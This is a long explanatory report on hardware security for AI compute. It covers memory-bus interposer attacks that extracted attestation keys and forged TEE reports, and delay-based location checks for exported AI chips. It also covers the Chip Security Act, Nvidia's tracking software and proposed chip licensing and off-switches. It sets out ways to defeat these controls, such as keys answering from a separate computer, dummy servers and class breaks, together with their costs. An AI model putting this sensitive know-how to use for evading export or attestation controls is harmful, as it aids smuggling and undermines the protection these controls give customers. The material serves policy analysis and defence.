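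Battering RAM redirected memory accesses as well as observing them. KU Leuven, which developed it with the University of Birmingham, says the attack's interposer costs less than €50. The team could read and change data inside SGX enclaves, and Keysight (2025) reports that the team could also falsify the attestation of virtual machines on AMD servers. A year earlier, the team had shown a similar attack, BadRAM, and AMD had added a startup check for it. Battering RAM began redirecting memory accesses only after that check had finished.

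The WireTap researchers then extended their work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a setup that cost less than $1,000 and that they could build with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. They compare this with about $170,000 for earlier equipment, a figure from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020). That earlier attack revealed only which addresses an enclave used.

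| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under €50 | Access to data in SGX enclaves, and false attestations on AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | The certified key of an Intel chip, and signing keys from a virtual machine on an AMD server |

These prices leave out the server and the researchers' time. TEE.fail also required changing the server's operating system, so an attacker needs both administrator access and physical access, which the owner of a server has.

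Intel's system was particularly vulnerable because its attestation keys pass through main memory, whereas AMD's stay in the security processor. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature, because learning the secret number k used to make it gave them the private key, as with the YubiKeys. The Intel server had all its updates and the best possible attestation status, so a careful customer would have had no reason to reject it.

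Researchers extracted signing keys from a customer's virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but the interposer could still read it on the wires. The program they attacked, OpenSSL, is designed not to reveal its key through timing, but this did not prevent the attack.

### One broken processor and Nvidia's scheme

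Chuang and colleagues used the Intel key to sign a false report that their software was running in a protected virtual machine. They then presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, so they did not need to read any keys from an Nvidia accelerator.

A customer who checked both reports would have found valid signatures from Intel and Nvidia, even though the AI workload was running without any protection. The genuine Nvidia report showed that a suitable accelerator existed somewhere, but the customer was relying on the virtual machine to use that accelerator and keep the data secret. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that the protected virtual machine is the trust anchor for Nvidia's confidential computing.

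They demonstrated this with two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running software in TEEs. One hosted programmers' notebooks, and the other was a front end for a language model.

They also examined blockchain services, whose computers often belong to strangers. In BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, a dishonest operator could read other people's plans and trade ahead of them undetected. Secret Network kept a global secret in expensive server processors, where it was no safer than the one in VideoCrypt's cards. All the computers that validated the network's transactions shared one master key, and the researchers obtained it after breaking into the enclave on a single machine.

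### The argument over physical access

Intel replied that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection it had promised. It cited a paper it published in 2021, which explained that this kind of encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore did not plan to list either attack in the public catalogue of security flaws. *TEE.fail* (2025) extends the list of affected processors to the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and to Xeon 6, but Intel's position is the same.

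AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither company intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. An update probably could not fix it, since Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that updates could not change the encryption hardware in existing processors. Some newer Xeons have an optional integrity check that makes attacks like Battering RAM harder, but Intel does not claim that it stops an attacker who only watches the memory.

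AMD has sometimes released updates for problems it considered outside its threat model, though its own rules don't require this. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from late 2025 for another such problem.

The makers have a reasonable case. A hacker who takes over a hypervisor can attack thousands of customers from another country, but someone with an interposer has to get into the building and open a server. TEEs still protect customers from the hacker. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead spell out the assumption that customers trust the cloud company to guard the hardware but not to operate the hypervisor.

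This is a strange way to divide one company, but it can make sense if far more people can log in to a server than can enter the room where it stands. KU Leuven mentions that maintenance staff and governments carrying out large-scale surveillance might get in, and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

However, these limits are easy to miss. Asad and Grunseid work at the same company as Asad's co-authors on the AMD paper, and both papers appeared in June 2026. Yet the introduction to Asad and Grunseid's paper lists "someone with physical access" among the people who can read an unprotected AI workload, then states that confidential computing closes this gap. KU Leuven describes the technology as designed to protect data "even from the cloud provider itself". A customer could reasonably conclude from either description that it no longer matters who has the server.

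### Certifying who runs the machine

If physical security matters, customers need to know who is providing it. Ordinary attestation proves that a chip is genuine but doesn't show whether it is in a guarded data centre or someone's garage.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) proposes a second certificate to show who operates a processor. A cloud company, bank or other organisation records the identity number of every processor it operates and signs a certificate for each one. The customer first checks the normal attestation, then compares its identity number with the one in the organisation's certificate.

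Suppose an attacker has extracted a key from an Intel server in his garage. He can forge a report and attach a certificate that a reputable cloud company has published for one of its own machines. But Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the garage server's chip number, which will not match the number in the cloud company's certificate.

The comparison adds about five milliseconds to the check. Sakurai uses the chip number because the attestation keys change with firmware updates, so the organisation would have to reissue any certificates tied to those keys after each update. If the organisation sells a server, it can revoke that server's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

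Intel and AMD already have something similar. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work only with its own processors. AMD lets registered cloud companies sign reports with a key that identifies the company instead of the individual chip. Sakurai's version would work with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, and any organisation could issue certificates. Another proposal uses a Trusted Platform Module in the server, but getting a signature from one takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and gives attackers another chip to target.

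TEE Anchor does not prove where a server is (the next section covers attempts to locate chips), and it does not make the processor harder to break. It assumes that the organisation keeps its servers secure and revokes certificates promptly. It also assumes that attackers need physical access, which BadFuse shows is not always true. Someone who took over a reputable company's Milan server remotely could extract its root seed and forge reports on another computer. The forged reports would contain the right chip number, so TEE Anchor would accept them.

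### When the adversary owns the machine

A certificate from the operator is useful to the hospital because the hospital and the cloud company have roughly the same interests. The company would lose business if its staff stole patient records, so it has a reason to lock the doors, watch its technicians and investigate anything suspicious. Banks similarly relied on supervision with the VISA module.

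The situation is different when the person guarding the machine is also the one the secret is meant to restrain. Pay-TV subscribers and console owners were in this position, and the anonymous operators of blockchain computers still are. A company could be too, if it has bought AI chips with restrictions it dislikes or received another company's model weights on its own servers. Such an owner has administrator access, can open the server at any time, and has no reason to report its own break-in.

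TEE Anchor would identify this owner correctly, but that would not stop the owner from installing an interposer. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places. For model weights, this could mean running them in a data centre that neither the customer nor its staff can enter unsupervised. If the weights have to run in the customer's building, the developer is relying on memory encryption that Intel says was not designed to resist someone with physical access.

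## 2022–2026: locating exported AI chips by their keys

The key that identifies an AI accelerator can also help show where it is. If a chip signs a challenge and returns it quickly, it can't be very far from the computer that sent the challenge. American lawmakers want chip makers to use this method, or some other check, to find out whether exported accelerators have ended up in China.

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but companies in many other countries can buy them and pass them on. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), who says a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia. Smugglers then relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears.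 Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

Nobody has a firm count of smuggled chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of chip tracking by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip.

In March 2026, American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), prosecutors say that a middleman company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. About $510 million of them allegedly went to China within a few weeks, through Taiwan and South-East Asia, in unmarked boxes. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that the defendants allegedly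 set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. No court had yet tested these accusations.

In a second case that month, according to the same article, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 chips worth $170 million. That is over $280,000 per chip, so the figure may refer to whole servers, which usually contain several chips.

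### From a delay to a distance

Delay-based location verification uses servers at known places, called landmarks. A check goes like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
4. It converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

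Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go there and back, so:

**maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2**

A chip whose answer takes 10 ms is at most 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and the network equipment and the chip both add delay.

Suppose a company in southern Malaysia has bought some accelerators, and a landmark server in Singapore times their responses. A chip that responds in 10 ms cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a response from there would take at least 26 ms.

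A circle with a radius of 1,000 km still covers several countries, but a second landmark can narrow the area. If the two landmarks are 1,500 km apart, and the chip answers the first in 10 ms and the second in 7 ms, it must be within 1,000 km of the first and 700 km of the second. The chip is therefore somewhere in the overlap of the two circles, an area about 200 km wide and 780 km long.

The owner can make a chip answer later but not earlier. Delaying the second answer by 3 ms expands the second circle to 1,000 km and widens the overlap to 500 km, but the chip is still inside it. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points out that an unusually large area would be a reason to investigate. Network congestion also only adds delay, so the landmark can send many challenges and use the fastest answer.

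The formula's 200 km per ms is the speed of light in glass fiber. Radio waves travel through air at almost 300 km per ms, so an owner with a chain of microwave links could answer from farther away than the formula allows. A more cautious calculation would use the higher speed. A ten-millisecond round trip would then put the chip at most 1,500 km from the landmark, which still rules out Shenzhen.

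Satellite navigation would be simpler, but its signals are too weak to reach a chip inside a data centre and are easy to fake.

### If the key answers from somewhere else

The delay shows how far away the key is, but the chip may be somewhere else. An owner who extracts the key can put it in an ordinary computer in Malaysia and send the accelerator to Shenzhen. The computer will pass every check. Forwarding each challenge to the accelerator in Shenzhen would fail, because the answer would come back too late.

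Other systems can sometimes detect a copied key because two devices use it. Here only one device has to use the key, since the computer in Malaysia can respond to the location checks while the smuggled accelerator sends nothing.

The attacks in the previous section extracted keys from Intel and AMD server processors, but not from Nvidia's accelerators. TEE.fail instead used a genuine Nvidia report from another computer, which would not work against a landmark that requires a reply from one particular chip and times that reply.

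Each accelerator has its own key, so the smuggler has to repeat the extraction for every chip. If this cost $1,000 each time, as in the first section's example, it would add only 2% to 3% to the price of a smuggled accelerator. But the smuggler needs the chip to work afterwards, so a method that often ruins a $40,000 accelerator is of little use to him. The greater danger is therefore probably a software or side-channel attack.

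### The H100 demonstration

Developers have tried delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports that the demonstration used ordinary Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks, so a tracking scheme might not need its own servers. IAPS estimates that a dedicated network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS research suggests the firmware update for the chips might cost less than $1 million, and both costs are small compared with the value of the chips.

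The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 km), while Dorsey claims only that it can identify the country. Both published claims describe the method in general and are not measurements from the H100 test.

An accuracy of 80 km looks optimistic for most places. By the formula above, the whole exchange, including the chip's calculation, would have to take no more than 0.8 ms. The landmark would have to be very close, and even 2 ms of extra delay would add 200 km to the radius.

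Telling which country a chip is in is harder near a border than when the choice is between southern Malaysia and China. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need an answer from a chip within 1.4 ms to show that the chip had not crossed the border.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and Republican Bill Huizenga introduced a similar bill in the House a week later. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) names Democrat Bill Foster as a co-leader of the House bill. Foster was a physicist before entering politics and had designed several chips.

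The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes it as a voice vote.

In June, Huizenga offered a revised version as an addition to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for accelerators that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the product. It can take several forms:

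- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
- delay-based location checks, which the amendment calls "ping-based"
- another method, or a combination, that Commerce finds convincing

Commerce can set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a law based on this version might not require anyone to track chips electronically. Such a law also could not force Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

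The version the committee approved in March directed Commerce to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June version replaces that phrase with "to the extent consistent with" Commerce's own recommendations, which gives the department more freedom to choose weak verification.

The June version also states that it does not direct Commerce to require anything that could hinder a chip's capability, such as a kill switch (a way to disable the chip remotely) or geofencing (which stops the chip from working outside a permitted area). This clause limits only what the Act itself directs Commerce to require, so it is narrower than the explicit ban the Action Fund describes. It doesn't forbid Nvidia to build a kill switch, and another clause leaves Commerce's existing enforcement powers unchanged.

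Within two years, Commerce would have to report on possible improvements, including the cost of disabling or getting round them on a large scale. Requiring this estimate is useful because it covers both the development cost F and the repetition cost c in the first section's inequality. The department could also waive the requirements if it found that they placed too great a burden on American competitiveness, that they harmed national security interests, and that a further condition about foreign chips was met.

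By July, the Act was also due to go into the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Eastland reported for Bloomberg in early December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final package, with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

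### Nvidia's own tracking software

While Congress worked on the bill, Nvidia was developing its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers, and it sends data on temperature, power use, faults and location to an online dashboard. News of the location feature came out in December 2025, and the service became generally available in May 2026. According to Exame, the feature works on the same principle as the H100 demonstration, using the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers to indicate which country it is in.

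Nvidia's technical description lists support for three generations of chips, Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attestation only for the last two. Without a signature from the chip, the service presumably has to rely on reports from the customer's server. The customer controls that server and could change the reports.

The software was optional at first, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it was unlikely to do much against smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia later required cloud companies in the region to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, which improves their access to scarce chips.

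On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before a Senate committee to answer questions about export controls. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia did not explain how it would enforce the rule or punish companies that ignored it.

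Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is fewer than the estimated number smuggled in 2024 alone, and the companies that enrolled voluntarily were probably the least likely to smuggle chips. The new requirement will be a better test, but it applies to neoclouds, and a shell company that only resells chips may not count as one.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own product now make this hard to defend as a claim about the basic technique. So does Foster's account of private discussions, reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives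 saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it.

But a method that works for cooperative customers may still fail against owners who try to defeat it. The industry's argument that nobody has tested tracking on a global scale is stronger here, because neither the demonstration nor Fleet Intelligence is known to have been tested against such owners.

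Nvidia also worries that foreign customers will see tracking as a back door. China has already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company replied that they contain no kill switches or back doors. The Action Fund answers that the tracking software would be open and under the owner's control, and could not read what the chip was calculating or stop it from working.

That reassures honest customers, but it also lets a smuggler remove the software. BSkyB had a similar problem when subscribers blocked its deactivation messages, and it could not tell whether a card had received them. A landmark can at least detect when a chip has stopped answering.

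The third objection is that some buyers may prefer Chinese chips if American ones come with tracking. Supporters reply that tracking would let the United States sell more chips to countries where it now fears smuggling. The alternative is broad restrictions, and Commerce said on 17 November that it would restrict shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The supporters' argument depends on the government loosening its rules for chips with security mechanisms. Huizenga's version has Commerce recommend looser rules, but the government doesn't have to adopt them.

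Some data centres are cut off from the Internet for security and could not respond to a landmark, so the Act allows inspections or company statements instead. It also allows more time than the original bill, which gave companies 180 days. Critics had objected that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but the June version requires no such changes. IAPS thought companies could introduce tracking in as little as six months.

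### When a chip does not answer

A chip may fail to answer because it has broken down, is in storage or has lost its connection. The owner may also have removed the software, or a smuggler may have taken the chip to China. The landmark receives no answer in any of these cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

Suppose a company has sold 100,000 chips abroad and smugglers have taken 1,000, none of which responds. If 5% of the other 99,000 also fail to respond in a given month, smuggled chips make up only 17% of the 5,950 that don't respond. If the company can reduce innocent failures to 0.5%, the share rises to 67%. A missing response is therefore much stronger evidence of smuggling when the system works reliably for honest customers.

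The pattern of missing responses also matters. One unresponsive chip at a large cloud company means very little, but if a newly founded distributor receives 500 chips and all of them stop responding within a week, an investigator has good reason to visit. A correctly signed response that is consistently too slow is also worth checking, though an indirect network route could be the cause.

The June version reflects some of this uncertainty. Commerce could require companies to report chips that fail a check, including any with signs of tampering, but would have to allow reasonable time for repairs.

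Even a well-founded suspicion may come too late to recover the chips, because a shell company can disappear before anyone investigates. The system also doesn't stop the chips from running (the next section covers chips that could stop). The most useful result may be that the maker refuses to send the next shipment.

### What an inspector can add

An inspector can see whether a machine is physically present, which a landmark cannot do. But the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly there to fool inspectors, so counting boxes and reading labels is not enough.

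The inspector would do better to make each chip sign a fresh challenge on the spot. A dummy server would fail because it has no key. A smuggler who had extracted the keys could hide a small computer inside the dummy to answer for the missing chips, but the inspector could then set a calculation that only a real accelerator could finish in time.

| What the owner has done | Remote location check | Inspector reads labels | Inspector tests each chip |
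|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced chips with dummies | No answer | May be fooled | Finds the dummies |
| Left extracted keys in an ordinary computer and moved the chips | Fooled | Finds the chips missing | Finds the chips missing |
| Put extracted keys inside dummies | Fooled | May be fooled | Needs the heavy calculation |
| Kept the chips but rented them to a Chinese company | No sign of a problem | No sign of a problem | No sign of a problem |

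An inspector can test a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a company has moved 100 of its 1,000 chips. If the inspector chooses 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, there is about a 96% chance that at least one will be missing.

This works only if the owner has no time to bring chips back or borrow others. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections rather than the random ones that are standard for nuclear sites. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the practical point is sound, and Commerce could deal with it in its detailed rules.

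In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to create work for ten more government employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. Their work would include writing regulations, processing licences and preparing reports, so they would have little time to inspect data centres around the world. Nvidia and other companies that profit from the sales would therefore do most of the checking.

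Counting a company's chips may not settle suspicions of smuggling, as the case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows. Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of its chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States had been investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, which the company denies, and that the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

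Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without moving them, by renting time on them over the Internet. Commerce issued an interim rule against this on 16 November. To enforce it, the department will need to know who a data centre's customers are, which it cannot learn from a chip's key and location.

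## 2023–2026: AI chips that need a licence to run

An accelerator that fails a location check still runs. Bill Foster, the congressman who co-leads the Chip Security Act in the House, plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 under which a chip would run only with an active licence, according to Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*.

Researchers call this offline licensing. Onni Aarne, Gabriel Kulp and their colleagues proposed the general idea, and Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file, so the chip does not need an Internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could request licences by email from another computer and carry them in.

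### How a licence works

Each licence contains a chip's ID number, a licence number and an amount of use, and the regulator signs all three together. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use this up in about a week. The process goes like this:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chips' ID numbers and any other information it requires, such as their location and purpose.
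2. The regulator signs a licence for each chip and sends it back.
3. The chip's firmware checks the signature with the regulator's public key. It also checks that the licence has the right ID and a higher number than any licence the chip has used before.
4. If everything is in order, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence, and stops if it can't find one.

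A chip without a licence could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which such a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. Intel's customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor they already have. Someone without a licence for an AI chip would lose nearly all of its functions, so they would have a much stronger reason to attack the lock than an Intel customer has.

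| Part of the scheme | What the owner could do without it |
|---|---|
| Regulator's signature | Write his own licences |
| Chip ID in the licence | Use one licence on thousands of chips |
| Licence number, and a counter that only goes up | Use one licence repeatedly on the same chip |
| Nonce (a fresh random number from the chip) | Reuse an old licence on a chip that has no secure record of past ones |
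| The chip's own private key | Falsely report that a chip has installed the new firmware or used up its licences |

The chip ID is not secret, so the owner gains nothing by reading it. But the owner must not be able to change it, or they could give 10,000 chips the same ID and run them all on one licence.

The counter is harder to provide, because the owner could copy ordinary flash memory before using a licence and restore it afterwards. He can't restore a broken fuse, but Petrie thought existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If a chip has 100 and each licence breaks one, the regulator can issue a licence only every 18 days over a five-year life. A smuggled chip might then run for another 18 days on its last licence.

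Instead of using a counter, the chip can send the regulator a random number, called a nonce, each time it starts and accept only a licence signed for that number. This also ties the licence to one chip, because other chips will have generated different numbers. The disadvantage is that thousands of chips would need new licences after a power cut, although the regulator could automatically sign requests from approved chips.

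Owners could also save up licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. To limit this, the regulator could refuse further licences until the chip signed a statement that it had used the earlier ones.

Petrie chose clock cycles as the measure of use because every chip can count them. A cycle count measures how long a chip has worked but not what it was doing. O'Gara and colleagues list other possible measures, including arithmetic operations, data sent to memory and energy. Using several of these would make tampering harder, because an owner who interfered with one meter would have to keep its readings consistent with the others.

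### Firmware, off-switches or a sealed enclosure

Petrie's firmware version needs secure boot, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and some secure permanent memory. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all of these. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that chips could have the feature within a year.

The firmware version offers little protection against physical attacks, and software alone can defeat existing meters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with full control of the host computer can reset or forge an accelerator's usage counters. Ansari considers a scheme based on these counters the weakest option because engineers designed them for debugging.

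Monfared and colleagues tried to measure use without trusting the chip. They gave it demanding calculations and timed the answers, which arrive later if the chip is busy with other work. They present the delay as a rough indicator of use, and the method cannot stop the chip from working.

In 2021, Nvidia used software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards, and within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Petrie thought licensing would probably be simpler, because the chip would not have to recognise a particular kind of work. But a similar mistake in signed firmware could unlock every chip able to install it.

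*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate locks, called "security blocks", into each new chip. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as sending data left or right according to its address. It has its own random number generator, signature checker and usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on. If the allowance runs out, the block stops performing its operation and the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

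The main version of this design stores no secret in the chip, because the blocks only check signatures, using a public key built into the circuit. Each block's nonce has 128 bits, so even if a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block every day for five years, the chance that any given new nonce matched an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

Petrie's estimate of the space required starts from a published signature circuit with about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. He rounds this up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the calculation is:

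**10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%**

The arithmetic is right, but it gives a share of the transistors rather than a measured area, and area also depends on wiring and on how tightly each circuit packs its transistors. Ansari thinks it would be hard to fit a block into 40,000 transistors once designers added glitch detectors and protection against side channels, though the main version has no secret for a side channel to reveal. If each block needed five times as many transistors, the share would still be only 2.5%. Fitting thousands of blocks into a chip without slowing it down may be a bigger problem, and Petrie acknowledges that they could complicate the layout.

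Having 10,000 blocks helps against an attacker who has to defeat them one at a time, but not if all the blocks share a design flaw or trust the same stolen key. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use symmetric keys and some that use no cryptography.

In one of these, a block and the regulator share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. After 100 licences, an attacker may know half of the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the 25 or so unknown bits in a new licence would take about a year, at one guess a second. An attacker who could keep requesting new selections until one contained mostly known bits would need much less time.

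In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a single strong enclosure instead. ARIA, a British government research-funding agency, commissioned their report on the design, called FlexHEG. The enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" that controls everything going in and out. This processor can measure how much calculation the chip does, sign statements about the chip's work, or require a licence for large jobs.

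If sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its private keys, as the IBM 4758 did. It can also permanently disable the AI chip by breaking fuses in it, so a false alarm could destroy an accelerator worth $40,000. The enclosure would also have to let out heat, about 700 watts for an H100, without giving an attacker a way in. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

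| | Firmware and existing counters | Embedded off-switches | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | In the chip's firmware | In thousands of small circuits | In one processor inside an enclosure |
| What it requires | A firmware update | A new chip design | An extra processor and an enclosure |
| Main strength | Could reach chips already sold | Many locks to defeat | Designers can concentrate protection in one place |
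| Main weakness | Little protection against physical attacks | Blocks have no enclosure, and may share a flaw | One successful break-in defeats it |
| State in April 2026 | Some components in use, no public licensing system | Design on paper | Design on paper |

According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured the off-switches or FlexHEG by April 2026, or tested either against physical attacks. The parts already in use, such as secure boot and attestation, were built for other purposes. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and developing enclosures for international agreements.

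### The cost of unlocking 10,000 chips

Petrie's off-switches are meant to stop even a secret project with a billion dollars from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. The inequality in the first section shows what this requires.

Suppose a smuggler can buy 10,000 licensed accelerators for $40,000 each and sell them unlocked for $60,000 each. The gain per chip, v, is $20,000. If he already has the chips when their licences run out, the $40,000 is spent either way, so v is the full $60,000. The table compares two ways of unlocking them, using invented costs.

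| | Per-unit break | Class break |
|---|---|---|
| Development, F | $20 million | $100 million |
| Unlocking each chip, c | $30,000 | $100 |
| Total cost for 10,000 chips | $320 million | $101 million |
| Result if he still has to buy the chips | $120 million loss | $99 million profit |
| Result if he already has them | $280 million profit | $499 million profit |

The class break costs five times as much to develop, but it becomes profitable at 5,026 chips, even if he has to buy them. With the per-unit break, he loses another $10,000 on every chip he buys, so the lock would discourage him from buying any.

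The same lock would not stop someone who already had the chips. This is a problem for another use supporters have in mind, halting chips around the world if AI becomes dangerous, because most of those chips would already be in their owners' data centres.

Damage to the chips is part of c. If one attempt in four destroys a $40,000 accelerator, the losses add about $13,000 to the cost of each chip that survives. The calculation assumes the attacker wants a profit, but a government might pay far more than the market price for chips it could not get elsewhere.

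A thief might achieve a class break without touching a chip. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could make licences for every chip that accepted that key. Anyone with the chip maker's firmware key could sign firmware that had no lock. Petrie suggests requiring several independent organisations to sign each licence, and making different batches of chips accept different keys.

Recovering from such a theft would be hard. The off-switches have the public key built into their circuits, so nobody could change it in existing chips. In the firmware version, an update could replace the key, but an owner with forged licences would have no reason to install it. FlexHEG could deal with this better, because its guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months.

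### Tamper evidence and three kinds of attacker

Ansari argues that a lock can be useful without being tamper-proof, and divides attackers into three tiers. The first is companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They would mostly look for software mistakes, which secure boot and signed firmware can address. The second is well-funded groups outside government, which could also use side channels and fault injection on selected chips.

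Governments are the third tier. They can fully reverse engineer a chip or rewire it with an ion beam, but Ansari thinks it is economically implausible for even a government to do this to thousands of chips. A greater danger is that a government could get a back door into the design or the factory, which would affect a whole production run.

Ansari says breaking the lock should cost more than complying with the rules for the first two tiers. Tampering by a government should leave evidence inspectors can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check whether countries have diverted nuclear material.

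This is a more realistic goal than a chip that nobody can break, and it suits an agreement between countries. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, compare the chips with a register, and cut open a few to look for changes.

Tamper evidence is much less useful against smuggling. As Weingart stressed, it is worthless unless someone checks for it, and a smuggler will not let inspectors into a secret data centre. O'Gara and colleagues also describe "openly adversarial" situations, in which attackers spend heavily and do not care who finds out. In both cases, security depends on the chip resisting tampering. A licensing scheme for exports therefore needs stronger tamper resistance than one for a treaty with inspections, even if the chips are identical.

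### The kill-switch dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator the company planned to sell in China. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that the chip could be tracked and turned off remotely, and demanded an explanation of its "backdoor safety risks". In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's remote shutdown technology was mature.

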